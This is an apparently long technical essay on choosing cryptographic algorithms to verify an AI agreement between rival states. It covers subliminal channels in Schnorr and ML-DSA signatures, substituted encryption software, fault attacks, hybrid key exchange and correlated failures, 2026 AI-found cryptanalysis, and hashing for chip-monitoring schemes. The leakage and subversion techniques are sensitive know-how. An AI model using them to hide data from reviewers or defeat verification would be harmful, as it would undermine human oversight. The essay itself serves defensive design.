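The earlier example of a Schnorr signature shows how the channel works. With the signing key a = 3, the random number k = 5 and the public hash value c = 4, the signer gets x = k + c·a = 17, which is 6 modulo 11. A recipient who knows the signing key can recover k by computing x − c·a = 6 − 12 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. If the device encrypts a message and uses the result as k, the recipient can read the message, while everyone else sees a valid signature with an apparently random k.

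Suppose State B supplied the signing software and knows the signing key. State A reviews every reading before releasing it but can't see what k contains. A full-size Schnorr signature can carry about 32 bytes, or 46 kilobytes a day at one signature a minute. Post-quantum signatures offer more room. *Subliminal channels in post-quantum digital signature schemes* (Galteland and Gjøsteen, 2019) examines the schemes submitted to NIST's competition for such channels. *Kilobyte-Bandwidth Subliminal Channels in FIPS 204 ML-DSA via Packed-Commitment Embedding* (Idrassi, 2026) works out the details for ML-DSA, whose signatures are structured similarly to Schnorr's. A recipient with part of the secret key can recover the random values from the signature, and the capacity is on the order of kilobytes per signature. Even one kilobyte a minute would be 1.4 megabytes a day, enough for a detailed account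 of what State A's chips are doing.

A narrower channel works even if the recipient doesn't have the signing key. The device signs the same reading repeatedly with different random numbers until the first byte of the signature matches the byte it is sending, which takes about 256 attempts. It can leak a 32-byte signing key this way in 32 signatures, or about half an hour. The recipient can then forge readings or use the wider channel.

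Combining algorithms makes this problem worse for State A. Two signatures together are unforgeable if either algorithm is secure, which gives State B a second safeguard against forgery. But they are free of hidden messages only if each signature is, so State A has a second channel to worry about.

### Removing the signer's choices

A signature scheme that uses no random numbers when signing leaves less room for a hidden message. Ed25519 is such a scheme, and ML-DSA has both a deterministic variant and a hedged one, which mixes in fresh randomness. But State A cannot tell from a valid signature whether the device followed the rule for choosing k.

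Someone with the signing key can check a signature by recomputing it. The states could retire each signing key after a month, time-stamp all the readings it signed, and then reveal the key to both sides. The time stamps would stop anyone from using the revealed key to add backdated readings. State A would recompute every signature and look for differences. State A would detect a leak only afterward, but State B would know that its tampering was likely to be discovered.

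Deterministic signatures also have a weakness. *Zirah* (2026), which describes a hardware device for ML-DSA signatures, notes that the choice between the deterministic and hedged variants matters for fault attacks, in which someone with physical access disturbs the chip during a calculation. In the Schnorr example, suppose State A makes the device sign the same reading twice, and a change in voltage alters c from 4 to 2 in the second calculation. Because k is still 5, the two results are 6 and 5 + 2·3 = 11, which is 0 modulo 11. Subtracting one from the other gives State A 6 = 2a, so the signing key is 3. Fresh randomness would have changed k and prevented this. The deterministic variant therefore protects State A from hidden messages but exposes State B to forgery by whoever holds the chip, which the hedged variant protects against.

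Jointly generated randomness can serve both purposes. The example again uses powers of 2 modulo 23, with exponents modulo 11:

1. The device picks k₁ = 5 and sends State A's reviewing system the value 2⁵ = 9.
2. The reviewing system picks k₂ = 4 at random and sends it to the device.
3. The device signs with k = k₁ + k₂ = 9.
4. The reviewing system checks that the signature uses 2⁹ = 6, which it can compute as 9 · 2⁴ without knowing k₁.

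The device has to fix k₁ before it receives k₂, so it can't choose k. State A never learns k₁, so it can't compute the signing key. The same exchange can also generate the signing key, with the public key in place of the value in step 4.

A small channel remains, because the device can sign or refuse depending on the result. Each choice between signing and reporting a fault can leak information, so State A should record all failures and limit retries. ML-DSA is harder to protect in this way because it normally discards several attempts before producing a signature, and its random values do not allow such a simple check. The states might therefore prefer the deterministic variant for the ML-DSA half of a hybrid, in a casing that makes fault attacks difficult.

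### Substituted algorithms

Encryption software can leak secrets in similar ways. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) defines an algorithm-substitution attack, which replaces the real encryption program with a subverted one. The attacker can read the resulting ciphertexts, but users cannot distinguish them from normal ones. For example, many encryption methods begin each message with a random public value. A subverted program can put the user's secret key there instead, encrypted under a key that only the attacker has.

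As with signatures, the obvious defence is to remove the random choices. If each message has exactly one correct ciphertext, a subverted program can leak information only by producing a wrong one. Bellare and colleagues prove that certain schemes of this kind resist substitution, but they assume that a subverted program's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly. Degabriele, Farshim and Poettering (2015), in *A More Cautious Approach to Security Against Mass Surveillance*, show that the result depends on this assumption, because no scheme, randomised or not, meets the original definition if the attacker accepts even a very rare decryption failure.

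Their objection is practical as well as technical. A subverted program can behave normally until it receives a particular input and then reveal its key. State A could easily deliver such a trigger to a monitoring chip, for instance by varying the power draw of its computers in a prearranged pattern.

State A can protect its own encryption by running two programs from different suppliers with the same key and the same random input. Correct programs produce identical ciphertexts, so the system sends a report only if the two match. This works because State A is allowed to know the key and the random input. The method suits the monitoring devices less well because two signing modules would need the same signing key, and the builder of either module might extract it.

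### What testing misses

Statistical tests can detect a generator that repeats itself or favours certain values, but not one whose output is predictable only to someone with a secret key. A manufacturer could encrypt the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a good cipher, use the results as the generator's output, and keep the key. The output would pass every practical statistical test, and the manufacturer could predict all of it.

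Known-answer tests compare a program's output for a fixed input with a stored result. In ScreenOS, the intruder changed the stored result along with Q, so the test still passed. Checkoway and colleagues found that the output of the altered versions was indistinguishable from that of the earlier ones. Combining two generators also makes it harder to notice that one has stopped working. The output of ScreenOS looked random whether or not X9.31 ran, and the certification laboratory missed the fault. Inspectors therefore need to test each source separately, before its output enters the combiner.

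Other tests look for side effects. Marchiori, Giron and colleagues built subverted versions of Kyber, from which NIST developed ML-KEM, and of the signature scheme Falcon. Timing measurements exposed the Falcon version when they tested it alone, but exposed neither attack within a TLS connection. Chowdhury, Mahapatra and colleagues (2022) look for sabotaged post-quantum signature software by running it on many varied inputs and measuring processor activity. This method is more promising against careless sabotage than against sabotage with a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a specific 64-bit value, a laboratory that tries a billion random values per second for a year has a 0.2% chance of finding it.

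Inspectors learn more from examining the design. Both states can compile the agreed source code separately and check that the results match the program in the device bit for bit. This check would have revealed the altered Q if the agreed source code contained the right one. To check the hardware, they can dismantle a random sample of devices, as in the design Anderson describes. If State B has tampered with ten of a hundred devices, dismantling twenty gives about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If it has tampered with only one, the chance is 20%, and that one device may be enough to leak what State B wants to know.

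## How independent the components are

Combining two algorithms helps most if they don't fail together. Even if both states have honest devices and sound random numbers, one discovery might break both algorithms. Two separate discoveries might also come so close together that nobody has time to replace either algorithm.

### The arithmetic of joint failure

Suppose one component of a hybrid has probability p of failing during the life of the treaty, and the other has probability q. If the failures are independent, both components fail with probability pq. For example, if p and q are both 10%, pq is 1%.

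If the failures tend to occur together, the probability is higher:

pq + ρ√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if they are independent and, when p = q, 1 if the components always fail together. For p = q = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, the second term is 0.3 · 0.09 = 0.027, so the total is 0.037. The hybrid is almost four times as likely to fail as it would be if the components were independent, but it is still much safer than one algorithm. These numbers are only illustrative, because cryptographers have seen too few breaks of serious algorithms to estimate ρ.

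A common cause, meaning a single event that defeats several components at once, could produce the same figure. Imagine a 3.2% chance of a discovery that breaks both components. If it doesn't happen, each component fails independently with probability 7%. Each still has a 10% chance of failing overall, and both fail with probability 3.7%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the common cause, so a third component barely helps unless it is immune to that cause:

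| Components, each with a 10% chance of failing | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|
| Two, fully independent | 1% |
| Two, exposed to the common cause | 3.7% |
| Three, all exposed to the common cause | 3.3% |
| Three, of which one is immune to the common cause | 0.37% |

The combiner can also fail by itself. Penninga (2026), writing on the mailing list of the group that maintains TLS, puts the chance of breaking a hybrid at pq + r. The term r covers keys that are not independent, unsound combiners, and sound combiners with programming errors. Penninga has seen all three in real software. A predictable random number generator that serves both components also belongs in r.

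With r = 0.02, the hybrid's probability of failure in the correlated example rises from 3.7% to about 5.7%. If r exceeded 6.3%, the hybrid would be more likely to fail than a single algorithm with flawless software. But no algorithm has flawless software, and a faulty combiner often leaves at least one component working, so the real break-even point is higher.

The probabilities also depend on how long the report must stay secret. A large quantum computer would break X25519, so for a report that must stay secret until 2047, p may be close to 1. If p is 1, the correlation term is zero and the hybrid's chance of failing is q plus r. X25519 helps only if ML-KEM fails and no large quantum computer is built before 2047.

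### Breaks that spread and breaks that did not

Rainbow was one of three finalists for NIST's first post-quantum signature standards. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many variables, which the signer can solve using a hidden layered structure. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed how to exploit the layers to recover the secret key, in about 53 hours on a laptop for the smallest proposed version.

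SIKE was broken five months after Rainbow. The two attacks used unrelated mathematics, and neither helped anyone attack lattice or elliptic-curve cryptography. These cases therefore support the assumption that different families of algorithms fail independently. A hybrid of Rainbow and Ed25519, for example, would have remained as secure as Ed25519. But a system that relied on SIKE for key exchange and Rainbow for signatures would have lost both within half a year. NIST's competition had drawn attention to many new algorithms at the same time, which may be one reason the breaks came so close together.

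Algorithms from the same family can share a weakness. In April 2024 Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a paper claiming a fast quantum algorithm for learning with errors, the general problem behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The claimed algorithm worked only if the modulus was large enough compared with the size of the lattice and the errors. D P (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, asked NIST's mailing list how much danger this posed to existing schemes.

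One participant compared the modulus with n², where n is the dimension. ML-KEM's modulus is 3,329 and its n is at least 512, so n² is at least 262,144 and the algorithm would not apply. ML-DSA looked worse because its modulus, 8,380,417, is larger than n² in every version. Another participant replied that the modulus had to be compared with a larger number, m², where m is roughly n times the logarithm of the modulus. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, m is about 1,024 · 23 = 23,552, and m² is about 555 million, which is larger than the modulus, so the algorithm would not apply to ML-DSA either.

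Divesh Aggarwal, a third participant, thought these comparisons were premature and that the proof should be checked first, because if the result was correct, others would extend it and break most lattice schemes. Eight days after the paper appeared, Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick independently found an error that Chen could not repair, and Chen withdrew the claim. If the proof had been right, a single paper would have put ML-KEM, ML-DSA and most other lattice algorithms in doubt at once.

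The July 2026 attack on HAWK, a lattice signature scheme, does not weaken ML-KEM or ML-DSA, which also use lattices. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years when, Anthropic reports, Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in its lattice that nobody had exploited before. For HAWK-256, a small version, the symmetry cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which removes much of its appeal. The symmetry is specific to HAWK, so two algorithms can both use lattices without sharing every weakness.

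Finding and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The same model sped up the best attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of the cipher AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, and found a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. It made minor improvements to attacks on the Salsa20 cipher and on SHA-1. None of these results threatens a full cipher in use. But one attacker made progress against several unrelated designs within a few months, which is hard to reconcile with full independence.

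### The week of November 30, 2026

On November 30, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that it had shown to several outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The most prominent was a quantum algorithm for problems on module lattices, the structured lattices used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

An ML-KEM secret consists of k polynomials, each of length n (k = 3 and n = 256 in ML-KEM-768). According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the computation the new algorithm needs for a fixed k grows only as n raised to a multiple of log n. Once n is large enough, this quasi-polynomial growth is far slower than the exponential growth cryptographers had believed applied to attacks.

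An example with invented step counts shows why this does not threaten the standards. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(20 log₂ n). At n = 256, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1280. The old attack is still faster at n = 4,096, but at n = 8,192 the new one is faster, taking 2^3380 steps compared with 2^4096.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA never reach that range. They keep n at 256 and gain strength by raising k, which makes the new algorithm slower still. The review group estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to attack the smallest versions. The result therefore has no practical effect on either standard.

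It weakens the theoretical case for the standards. The group expects improvements soon, but considers it an open question whether they will ever reduce the computation needed to attack the standards. Ryan adds that FN-DSA, the forthcoming standard version of Falcon, uses the same kind of structure and needs the same reassessment. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics of ML-KEM and ML-DSA over the long run.

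Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no faster quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of its other results strengthened the theory behind unstructured lattices. The review group also mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. These use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a general conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve, so a result from a distant part of computer science can affect cryptography.

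On December 2, NSA (2026) told the owners and suppliers of US national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It cited quantum computers and recent discoveries by AI companies that affected some cryptography in use. In a joint statement the same day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), NSA, and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) wrote that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies did not name any algorithm.

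Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, explains that the warning and the lattice results were separate matters, though many people assumed that the warning referred to those results. NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and would soon set an earlier date for retiring classical algorithms. It did not name the affected algorithms either.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that each company had discovered flaws in certain algorithms that secure internet traffic, in both cases while testing unreleased models. These flaws lie in the mathematics of the algorithms. They leave NIST's post-quantum standards untouched and have nothing to do with the lattice papers. The companies are withholding their methods but plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by mid-2027, several years ahead of schedule.

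Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which NSA had briefed, also confirmed a discovery. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). The centre said the discovery concerned other algorithms currently in use.

### Which algorithms are affected

In its technical advisory, NSA tells operators to record where they use algorithms it does not approve. Examples include EdDSA (the family that includes Ed25519) and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521. The examples do not include RSA, and NSA accepts 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a stopgap for root certificates.

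Valsorda thinks 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weakened, mainly because of this list. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a better quantum algorithm would not be a serious threat without a better quantum computer, and nobody has mentioned one. The phrase "immediate and widespread" could then mean that an attack is barely practical and only a few organisations can afford it.

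Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, does not infer a new attack from the guidance. NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the same choices would have appeared with or without one. Hurst thinks the public wording is not enough to tell whether such an attack exists. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that NSA had approved none of them for national security systems.

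Hurst seems right about the advisory. Later statements narrow the question somewhat, because the companies present post-quantum algorithms as the remedy. These replace classical public-key algorithms, so they would not help much if the weakness were in a hash function or a cipher. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier, whom Soghoian cites, heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken, though cryptographers use "broken" even for attacks far from practical. Cloudflare received a briefing, and its chief executive, Matthew Prince, advises people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. Valsorda's reading is therefore plausible, perhaps even likely, but nobody has confirmed it in public.

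Valsorda and Hurst agree on what to do about secret traffic, which is to start using hybrid key exchange with ML-KEM now.

### AI as a common cause

If Valsorda is right, AI systems found weaknesses related to both halves of X25519MLKEM768 within a few months. The weaknesses are mathematically unrelated, so no single discovery undermined both halves. But the same kind of attacker found both weaknesses, and that alone can make failures correlated.

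In a simple model, there is a 20% chance that AI cryptanalysis advances so far that each component fails with probability 40%. Otherwise, each fails with probability 2.5%. Each component's overall chance of failing is 10%, because 0.2 · 0.4 + 0.8 · 0.025 = 0.1. Both fail with probability 0.2 · 0.4² + 0.8 · 0.025² = 0.0325, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. This correlation can arise even if the two algorithms share no mathematics.

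A third component helps more against AI cryptanalysis than against a single discovery that breaks every algorithm. It lowers the chance of total failure from 3.3% to 1.3%, because the attacker must still find a separate weakness in each algorithm. The benefit of diversity is still smaller than multiplying the individual probabilities would suggest.

The events of 2026 make AI a credible common cause of failure, but nobody is known to have broken both halves of a hybrid in use. HAWK was only a candidate, and the lattice algorithm needs a quantum computer and an impractically large number of steps. Outsiders can't judge how practical the undisclosed attacks are.

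Failed attacks also provide some reassurance. Valsorda is reassured that AI companies are examining ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that the lattice papers are apparently the worst they have found. The evidence would be stronger if the companies described their failures. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks them to publish what they tried, which systems resisted, and how much effort they spent on each.

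Rival states also care which of them learns of a break first. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government, which decided with them what to disclose and when. If State A's companies made such a discovery, State A could know which component had failed while State B was still trying to work it out from the wording of an advisory. The two companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. Breaks that come close together would also undermine the plan to replace one failed component while the other is still secure.

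### The dispute over hybrids

NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) expresses confidence in ML-KEM and ML-DSA alone and tells operators of national security systems not to use hybrids without a specific exception. NSA's main argument is that security products fail more often because of programming and configuration errors than because somebody breaks an algorithm, so spending money on a more complicated design can make a system less secure. Hybrids also require all parties to support the same combination, and users will have to migrate again when they drop the classical half.

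The NSA already allowed some hybrids for practical reasons. In IKEv2, a protocol for encrypted links between networks, the first message is too small for an ML-KEM-1024 public key. The two sides therefore perform a small classical key exchange first and send the larger key through the resulting encrypted channel.

According to Valsorda, an NSA advisory from December 2026 tells organisations that need a hybrid key exchange to follow RFC 10024, the standard that defines X25519MLKEM768. This goes further than NSA's 2024 document, but that document already accepted that product availability might lead to hybrids, and the new advice covers only key exchange and does not require a hybrid. The change is therefore smaller than the reversal Valsorda considers it to be. He attributes it to NSA wanting to get ML-KEM into use by the quickest available route.

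By contrast, the German and French cybersecurity agencies, BSI and ANSSI, have long recommended combining lattice algorithms with classical ones during the transition, because the newer algorithms have had less scrutiny. But both consider hash-based signatures safe to use alone.

Daniel Bernstein, who designed X25519, argues in *Understanding lattice risks* (cr.yp.to blog, 2026) for keeping elliptic curves. He compares the curve to a seatbelt because it adds almost no overhead and limits the damage if something else goes wrong. Much of his argument concerns software. The reference program for Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, needed three rounds of emergency repairs because its running time could reveal secrets. An attacker who used such a flaw to recover the ML-KEM secret would still have to break X25519.

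His other argument is that attacks on lattices keep improving. A 2010 paper estimated that breaking a certain dimension-256 lattice system would take about 2^150 operations, but later papers reduced that number so much that newer designs use far larger dimensions. Further improvements appeared in October and December 2025. In February 2026, another paper claimed to reduce the work of attacking ML-KEM by a few bits by exploiting its module structure.

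Bernstein also asked whether the distinction between k = 1 and larger k would hold. Quantum attacks had already broken some schemes based on the simplest structured lattices, those with k = 1, and Kyber's designers chose larger k partly for that reason. Five months after Bernstein asked, Anthropic's algorithm covered every fixed k, though only in theory. This supports his general worry about structured lattices but does not show that ML-KEM is weak today.

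Implementers such as Penninga reply that combining algorithms introduces its own mistakes. Penninga made this point about signatures in particular, because composite signatures can lose strong unforgeability and some protocol designers will misjudge whether they need it.

Much of this disagreement is about the size of q and r. If X25519 has a 50% chance of failing before 2047, ML-KEM has a 1% chance, and the failures are independent, the hybrid lowers the risk from 1% to 0.5%. A combiner with more than a 0.5% chance of failing would then cancel the benefit. If ML-KEM's chance of failing is 10%, the hybrid lowers the risk by five percentage points, and even a rather unreliable combiner is worth having. After November 30, it is hard to justify an estimate as low as 1% for ML-KEM over twenty years.

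The value of r also differs between hybrids. X25519MLKEM768 protects most browser traffic, so engineers have many chances to find mistakes in it. A combination that two governments design for themselves would get much less testing. Hybrid signatures add the risks of stripping and of verifiers that check only one half. The case for a hybrid is therefore stronger for key exchange than for signatures.

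If 256-bit curves turn out to be weak, the hybrid offers less protection against a break of ML-KEM, but it is still no easier to break than ML-KEM alone, apart from r. Even a weakened curve may make the traffic expensive to read. With a new key every minute, a year of traffic uses about 526,000 keys. If breaking each one cost $10,000, reading the whole year's traffic would cost about $5 billion, even for someone who had already broken ML-KEM. This protection would largely disappear if the attacker could do most of the work once for the whole curve, as with the 512-bit primes in Diffie-Hellman.

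The review group supports hybrids but cares most about the choice of components. It encourages combining schemes with different mathematical foundations and urges NIST to standardise more such schemes, even if they are less efficient.

### What common pairings share

The table compares possible pairings. Some combine two post-quantum algorithms, so they are not hybrids in the narrow sense. FrodoKEM is a KEM based on unstructured lattices.

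| Pairing | Broken by a large quantum computer | Shared algebraic structure | Internal hash functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 and ML-KEM | X25519 only | None | SHA-3 family, in ML-KEM only |
| FrodoKEM and ML-KEM | Neither, as far as anyone knows | Both use lattices, but only ML-KEM's have the special structure | SHA-3 family in both |
| Classic McEliece and ML-KEM | Neither, as far as anyone knows | None | SHA-3 family in both |
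| RSA and ECDSA | Both | Both contain a repeating pattern that a quantum computer can find | Usually SHA-2 in both |
| Ed25519 and ML-DSA | Ed25519 only | None | SHA-2 and SHA-3 families |
| FN-DSA and ML-DSA | Neither, as far as anyone knows | Same kind of structured lattice | SHA-3 family in both |
| SLH-DSA (SHA-2 version) and ML-DSA | Neither, as far as anyone knows | None | SHA-2 and SHA-3 families |

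An attacker with an ordinary computer needs different methods to break RSA and ECDSA, but one quantum algorithm breaks both. FN-DSA and ML-DSA would both be at risk if somebody made Anthropic's lattice algorithm practical. FrodoKEM would probably survive that, since it lacks the structure the algorithm exploits, but a general improvement in lattice attacks would weaken both FrodoKEM and ML-KEM.

Once quantum computers arrive, Classic McEliece is the KEM most clearly independent of ML-KEM, and the SHA-2 version of SLH-DSA is the signature scheme most clearly independent of ML-DSA. SLH-DSA also has a version based on SHAKE256, but ML-DSA uses that function too, so a serious break of SHAKE256 could defeat both signatures.

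National rules can limit this diversity. NSA's approved algorithms for key exchange and general-purpose signatures both rely on module lattices. Its list excludes SLH-DSA and, for general use, SHA-3, because more algorithms make it harder for systems to work together. The list does allow two other hash-based schemes for signing software. A state that followed these rules strictly could not use either of the most diverse pairings in the table.

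Two algorithms can also fail together because they run in the same software library. In 2014 engineers discovered Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let attackers read a server's memory, including its keys. A bug of this kind can expose both secrets of a hybrid at once, whatever mathematics they rely on. Soghoian mentions reports that NSA had known about Heartbleed for years, which the agency denied. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found programming errors in several major cryptographic libraries, so AI can uncover shared flaws of this kind too.

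Running the components in separate processes, with libraries from different suppliers, reduces this risk. It does not make the software fully independent, because programmers copy from one another and make similar mistakes. According to the cr.yp.to blog, most libraries for Kyber or ML-KEM needed a fix for the same timing flaw, KyberSlash. Two suppliers' versions of ML-KEM could therefore easily have leaked the same secret in the same way.

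## Choosing primitives for an AI agreement between rival states

Researchers have proposed several ways to verify an AI agreement, most of which use hashes and signatures. Their papers concentrate on hardware and inspections, so two states that adopted these ideas would still have to choose most of the algorithms and decide what to do when one fails.

### What the proposals specify

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that AI chips save a copy of the model weights in their memory at random moments. The chip hashes the copy and either stores the hash or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspecting side trusts. The developer keeps a training transcript (the training data, settings and intermediate versions of the model) and gives the inspectors hashes of it. The inspectors later examine a random sample of chips and ask for a transcript that accounts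 for the saved weights. They check the transcript by repeating short stretches of training on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. Shavit calls for a "publicly-agreed cryptographic hash function", but in the main text does not name that function or a signature algorithm, or give a plan for replacing either.

The transcripts need a stronger hash function than the saved weights do, because a weakening hash function would endanger the transcripts long before the weights. State A can take its time writing a transcript, so it needs only a collision attack to cheat. But the chip hashes the weights at a moment State A cannot predict, and every training step changes them. To cheat on the weights, State A would need a new collision for each step, or a second-preimage attack to replace the weights afterwards.

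A broken signature algorithm could do more damage. Shavit's chips run only firmware (built-in control software) that carries a valid signature. If State A could forge a valid signature, it could install firmware that never saves any weights.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that hashes the data entering or leaving a data centre. Both sides can watch its output through passive optical splitters, so they do not need a processor that both trust. The paper uses SHA-256 to estimate storage and suggests SHA3-256 for the hardware. Twelve SHA3-256 circuits could process about 410 gigabits per second on 13% of a $4,000 chip. The paper does not use the two functions together or describe a plan for replacing one if it is broken.

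The storage needed for two hash functions would be manageable. In the worst case, every token (a word or part of a word) gets its own hash, so 100,000 AI chips produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. A second function would double this to 400 petabytes, but hashing 100 tokens at a time would cut the total to 4 petabytes.

Such short texts are also easy to guess from their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could work out any sequence of six tokens within a month if each token had 1,000 plausible values, or twenty tokens if each had only ten. Longer inputs are harder to guess, but hashing each input together with a secret random string would protect even very predictable text.

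*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines a different kind of redundancy, with six layers of verification that include security features on chips, taps on network cables, sensors and whistleblower programmes. It also suggests running the same computation on devices from different suppliers to expose backdoors, and revoking stolen keys. Whistleblowers could still report if a signature algorithm were broken, but if the chips, taps and sensors all used that algorithm, three of the six layers could fail together.

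In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) propose special verification hardware in data centres, together with a separate data centre that both sides have checked. They are optimistic partly because cryptography already secures the internet worldwide. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 affect some of that cryptography, so this precedent is less reassuring than it was in 2025.

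*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes AI chips in sealed enclosures, each with a small processor that monitors the chip. Tampering with the enclosure erases the secret key that signs the chip's reports. This prevents an attacker from opening the enclosure to steal the key, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can compute the secret key from the public key.

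*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a processor that accepts an update only if enough named parties have approved it. The updates are meant to keep up with changes in AI and the rules for it, but the two states could use the same mechanism to replace a cryptographic algorithm. Among these proposals, it is the most useful starting point for dealing with a broken primitive.

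The designers still have time to include a second algorithm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists computation meters on chips and proofs of training among the mechanisms a treaty would need most, and classifies both as still in research and development.

### When each state nominates an algorithm

Rival states may not trust each other's standards. For hash functions, a simple solution is for each state to nominate one and for both states to hash every record with the two functions. State B then has to trust only its own nominee, because State A would need a collision under both functions, and a secret weakness planted in its own nominee would not be enough. State A does not have to trust State B's nominee either, because Halevi–Micali commitments keep State A's records secret however weak the hash functions are.

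The states must publish both outputs in full, since XORing them does not guarantee that the combination stays secure if one function fails. Each state should also write its own software for both functions from the published specifications.

This arrangement settles the question of trust, but the two nominees may still have similar designs and fail together. The table compares four candidates:

| Hash function | Origin | Inner design | Overlap with SHA-256 |
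|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 | NSA, published by NIST | 256-bit state, 64 steps per block | |
| SM3 | China | 256-bit state, 64 steps per block | Very similar structure |
| Streebog | Russia | 512-bit state, built around a lookup table | Also iterated, but with different steps |
| SHA3-256 | European team that won NIST's public competition | 1,600-bit state, 24 rounds | Very little |

China announced the hash function SM3 in 2010. Its designers included Xiaoyun Wang, who had led the 2005 attack on SHA-1. An IETF draft describes SM3 as similar to SHA-2, with a more complex step and a stronger influence of the message on each step. Like SHA-256, SM3 reads the message in 512-bit blocks. From the 17th step on, it also uses SHA-256's two logical operations, one of which takes the majority of three bits while the other uses one bit to choose between two others.

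SM3 and SHA-256 also share an overall construction. Both work like a block cipher that encrypts the state with the message block as the key, then combine the result with the old state. Wang and Shen describe this construction for SM3 in *Preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on step-reduced SM3 hash function*. Their attacks for finding an input with a given hash reach 30 of SM3's 64 steps, so the attacks do not threaten the full function.

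If someone found a much better attack on SHA-256, cryptanalysts would surely try it on SM3 next. SM3's extra complexity might stop the attack, but a treaty should not depend on that. SHA-256 and SHA3-256 make a more diverse pair than SHA-256 and SM3, even though both are American standards.

Streebog raises a different concern. Its designers did not explain how they made its S-box, a fixed table that replaces each byte with another and makes the function hard to describe with simple equations. Perrin and two colleagues later recovered two different hidden structures in the table, which the Russian block cipher Kuznyechik also uses.

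Perrin's *Partitions in the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* then identified a third structure, which comes from a small family of tables related to logarithms in finite fields. In *Structure in the S-box of the Russian algorithms (RFC 6986, RFC 7801)*, a message to an internet cryptography group, Perrin (2019) concluded that the designers had used this structure on purpose and had not disclosed it. Perrin knew of no attack that exploited it but urged caution. Another message, *New Results on the Russian S-box* (Perrin, 2019), added that the designers had claimed to generate the table at random.

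Defenders of the table had responded to the earlier discoveries in a memo to an ISO/IEC working group on cryptography standards, writing that "No secret structure was enforced" and that any such table has many possible representations. The second claim is true, but very few tables have a short representation. There are about 2^1684 ways to arrange 256 different bytes in a table, but only about 2^800 descriptions fit into 100 bytes. A random table would therefore have such a short description with a probability of at most about 2^−884, so a structure as simple as Perrin's is almost certainly deliberate.

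A deliberate structure is not necessarily a backdoor. *On the S-Box of Streebog and Kuznyechik* points out that a designer of the Belarusian standard BelT openly explained why its table also has an algebraic structure. Analysts need to know the structure to check whether the table interacts badly with another part of the algorithm.

State B could still accept Streebog as State A's nominee, as long as State B's own function is sound. But it should not treat Streebog and Kuznyechik as independent components, because they use the same substitution table. If the nominees are as similar as SHA-256 and SM3, the states should add SHA3-256 as a third function, which adds only 32 bytes to each published record.

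China's SM2 and Russia's current signature standard both use elliptic curves, as ECDSA does. A large quantum computer would break all three, so a combination of national signatures could satisfy both governments even though all the signatures would fail together.

### The protocol from 2027 to 2042

The table shows one reasonable choice for State A and State B. It assumes State A is being inspected. The two states would swap roles when State B is inspected.

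| Step | Components | Party protected | Approximate cost | What the components still share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to records | SHA-256 and SHA3-256 | State B against changed records, State A against disclosure | 64 published bytes per file, less than 0.1% extra storage | State A's random number generator |
| Sign readings | ML-DSA and SLH-DSA | State B against forgery by State A, State A against fabrication by State B | 1.9 GB per device per year | The device and its sensors |
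| Send reports | P-384, ML-KEM-1024 and Classic McEliece | State A against other states | About 1 MB per day, plus 3.3 KB per connection | Random number generators, key derivation, software at both ends |
| Choose samples | One random string from each state, fixed with a two-hash commitment | Both | Less than 1 KB per draw | The rules for a refusal to open |
| Prove totals | One pairing-based and one hash-based proof | State B against false statements | From about 100 KB per statement, plus much computing time | The secret data and the exact statement |

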